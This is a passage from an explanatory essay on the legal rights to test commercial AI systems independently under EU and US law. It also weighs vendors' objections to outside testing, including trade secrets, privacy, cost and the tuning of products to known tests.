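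These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*. But in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements for listed uses such as hiring and policing now apply from 2 December 2027, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Until those dates, the authorities have the power to see source code but few requirements to check it against.

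The same amendment made the AI Office the main supervisor of some finished AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities still supervise police systems and several other groups. The change also took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

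Article 77 of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request technical testing of a high-risk system if the documents do not show whether it has broken rights law. The market surveillance authority must organise the testing within a reasonable time and involve the requesting body closely. An equality body could propose its own test cases, but the article does not specify whose data the authority must use. Universities, charities and people whom the system has harmed have no such right to request testing.

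The authorities may also lack the equipment to run these tests, so *Article 84* requires the European Commission to designate one or more testing centres to support them. Such a centre could act as a neutral host, but only for the authorities.

The Digital Services Act gives researchers their own rights to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator can require one of these companies to give approved researchers internal data for studying large-scale risks in the EU. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for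 this procedure have applied since 29 October 2025.

Article 40(12) gives researchers quicker access to data that is already public on the platform, and it can override a contract. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X's terms forbade eligible researchers from collecting public data independently.

Article 40 lets researchers study a platform's records of what its recommendation system showed people, but not feed invented users or their own videos into the system and compare the results. Regulators can also demand explanations of how an algorithm works and how the company tested it.

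### What American law compels

No US federal statute gives outside evaluators a general right to test a commercial AI system. A defendant may get access through a court, as Pickett did. The proposed Rule 707 would not add a right to run tests.

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants or employees unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, usually using employers' past records. The law therefore requires a test on data from outside the vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and past records cannot show how the tool would have treated people who never applied.

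Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. They must include how they use outside evaluators, but the act does not require them to give any evaluator access.

The federal government also offers voluntary tests. In July 2026, NIST (2026) described a new programme in which developers can submit AI models to be tested in a closed environment on unseen data. It extends the approach of NIST's face recognition tests to other tasks.

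None of these American or European laws gives ordinary outsiders the right to run a vendor's system on their own data. Customers come closest, because they already have a working copy or account.

### Vendors' objections

The disagreement over outside testing is mostly about when it is appropriate, since vendors rarely reject it altogether. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of leading AI developers, says outside assessments can add independence and expertise "where appropriate".

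Many vendors object that testing would expose trade secrets, but a test of outputs, such as NIST's face recognition tests, reveals little about how a product works. Auditors sometimes do need internal records, and *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under strict terms. The objection is stronger when a test involves very large numbers of queries, because a rival could train a cheaper model on the answers. It also applies to some internal evidence that an evaluator can't publish without revealing the method behind it. Neither problem justifies stopping a customer from publishing an error rate.

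Patient privacy is a good reason not to share medical records, but outsiders who bring their own data do not need the vendor's. A trusted research environment, as in the London test, also keeps the outsiders' records away from the vendor. This is not possible for a product that runs only on the vendor's servers, because every test sends records there. Results for very small groups can also identify people. A hospital can merge such groups before publishing, although this may hide a failure region.

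Some vendors fear that published failures will help criminals, and a list of prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards could do so. Evaluators can warn the vendor first, then publish the failure rate and the type of prompt but not the exact words. Leaving out the words makes the test harder for others to repeat, and ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, recommends that evaluators make repetition possible where feasible. For tests involving biological or cyber weapons, secrecy is sometimes more important than repeatability. The risk is small for a sepsis alarm, because a criminal gains almost nothing from knowing how many cases it misses.

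Vendors also object that outsiders' data do not represent the product's intended users. Sometimes they are right, as when an evaluator tests software meant for adults on children. Lin and colleagues argue that a performance claim applies only to the users and conditions covered by the measurements behind it, which limits the vendor's figures as much as the outsider's result. A hospital's own patients are the right sample for that hospital's decision. To avoid a later argument, the evaluator can ask the vendor before the test to state in writing which patients or images the product is meant for.

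Cost is a bigger problem for some vendors than for others. Preparing software for the London test took at least 96 days, and a start-up may not have the staff. Computing is often cheap. Adan and colleagues report that a Barcelona team tested its fetal ultrasound model on scans from five African countries using one ordinary graphics card. Expert labels usually cost more, though Trillium found large failures with only 410 X-rays, and a shared test lets many buyers use one set of labels. But a law that made every vendor pay for its own large test would favour big companies, so there is a case for public funding.

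The last objection is that vendors will tune their products to any test they know about, so its results will no longer be very informative. If the test closely resembles real use, tuning to it may improve the product. Otherwise, the host can keep the data secret and replace some of it regularly.

Secret data only partly solve the problem, because a vendor can submit many versions and advertise the best score. Suppose ten versions of an alarm all have a true sensitivity of 90% but miss different patients. On 500 true cases, the best of the ten will typically score about 92% by chance. The host can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions, publishing all scores, or retesting the winner on new patients.
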